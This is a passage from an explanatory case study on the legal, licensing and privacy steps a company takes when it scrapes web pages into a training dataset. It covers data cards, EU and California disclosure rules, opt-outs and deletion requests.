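If someone later produces a copy of a page, the company can compute the copy's fingerprint to check whether it used that exact text. The fingerprint won't match if even one word has changed. The company also can't use it to measure how much of the page's wording the pair kept, so it has to rely on its saved test results for that. French law generally gives people five years to bring a civil claim, so the company plans to keep the record for at least five years after it last distributes the dataset.

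### The licence and the data card

The company releases the dataset under CC0 because a request for credit under CC BY would be hard to enforce. It also explains in a notice that CC0 covers only the company's own rights and that a few pairs may still contain other people's expression.

People must give an email address before downloading the dataset, because the company could not otherwise tell them about deletions. This makes the release a little less open, and the company has to look after the addresses, which are personal data.

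The data card, a short description published with the dataset, is voluntary. The company writes it to cover the questions that the dataset's users will have to answer. At roughly 60 tokens per pair, the dataset has about 30 million tokens. It would have to be a thousand times larger before a developer that trains on a trillion tokens of public text had to name it in the EU summary. That developer still needs a general description for the summary, so the card gives the languages, the collection dates and the type of content. It also lists the opt-outs that the company honoured. For AB 2013, the card gives the number of pairs, how the company cleaned them, and whether they may include copyrighted material or personal information. It also lists known weaknesses, including the 1,500 pairs that the second trial could not rule out.

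### Handling complaints

The retired pilot hears about the dataset and asks whether he is in it. The company kept no usernames, so it asks him for the address of the thread. The filter had removed his own post, but one pair made from another member's reply mentions a Harwich pilot who gave up lifting hives. The company deletes the pair, releases version 1.1 and emails everyone who downloaded the earlier version, giving the pair's number but not its text. It also runs the search for personal stories again because it may have missed other pairs like this one.

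A gardening magazine then opts out and asks the company to remove 1,050 pairs made from 300 of its articles. The company may have no duty to do so, because the magazine opted out after the copying and the pairs appear to contain only facts. Agreeing could also encourage other websites to demand the same. But the pairs make up only about 0.2% of the dataset, and removing them avoids a dispute over whether rewriting counts as mining, so the company leaves them out of the next version without admitting that it had to. It records the date and outcome of each complaint in the log, along with which version changed.

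### If the sources are openly licensed

Suppose instead that every page has a Creative Commons licence, with 150,000 under CC BY, 60,000 under CC BY-SA (share-alike) and 40,000 under a non-commercial licence. The company checks licences instead of relying on the mining exception. It drops the non-commercial pages because it wants businesses to use the dataset, and publishes the share-alike material as a separate file under CC BY-SA.

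It no longer has to delete the pages for copyright reasons, and may publish passages beside the answers. It could keep the 21,000 pairs with long runs of shared wording if they give credit and carry the right licence. It would then use the wording test to label pairs instead of removing them.

The company still has to do the same privacy work, and giving credit can make it harder. A licence may require the company to link to a forum member's post, which leads readers to that person. The company can't expose someone unlawfully to satisfy a licence, so it should leave out any pair that needs credit and describes a private person's life.

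### If the dataset stays in-house

If the company keeps the dataset for itself, it doesn't need a public licence, a data card or a list of downloaders. It could also relax the limit on shared wording, since it would not be distributing the text. But it still copies the pages and processes personal data, so it still needs the opt-out checks, the assessments, the notice and the filters. A provenance record is still useful, because a regulator or a court may ask about an unpublished dataset.

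The disclosure laws matter once the company trains a model on the dataset and releases it. California would require a summary for a hobby chatbot fine-tuned from an open model if Californians could use it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company would generally become a provider of a general-purpose model only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. It would then have to publish a summary covering the data it added, name the generator and, on the better reading of the form, list the most heavily scraped forums and news sites.
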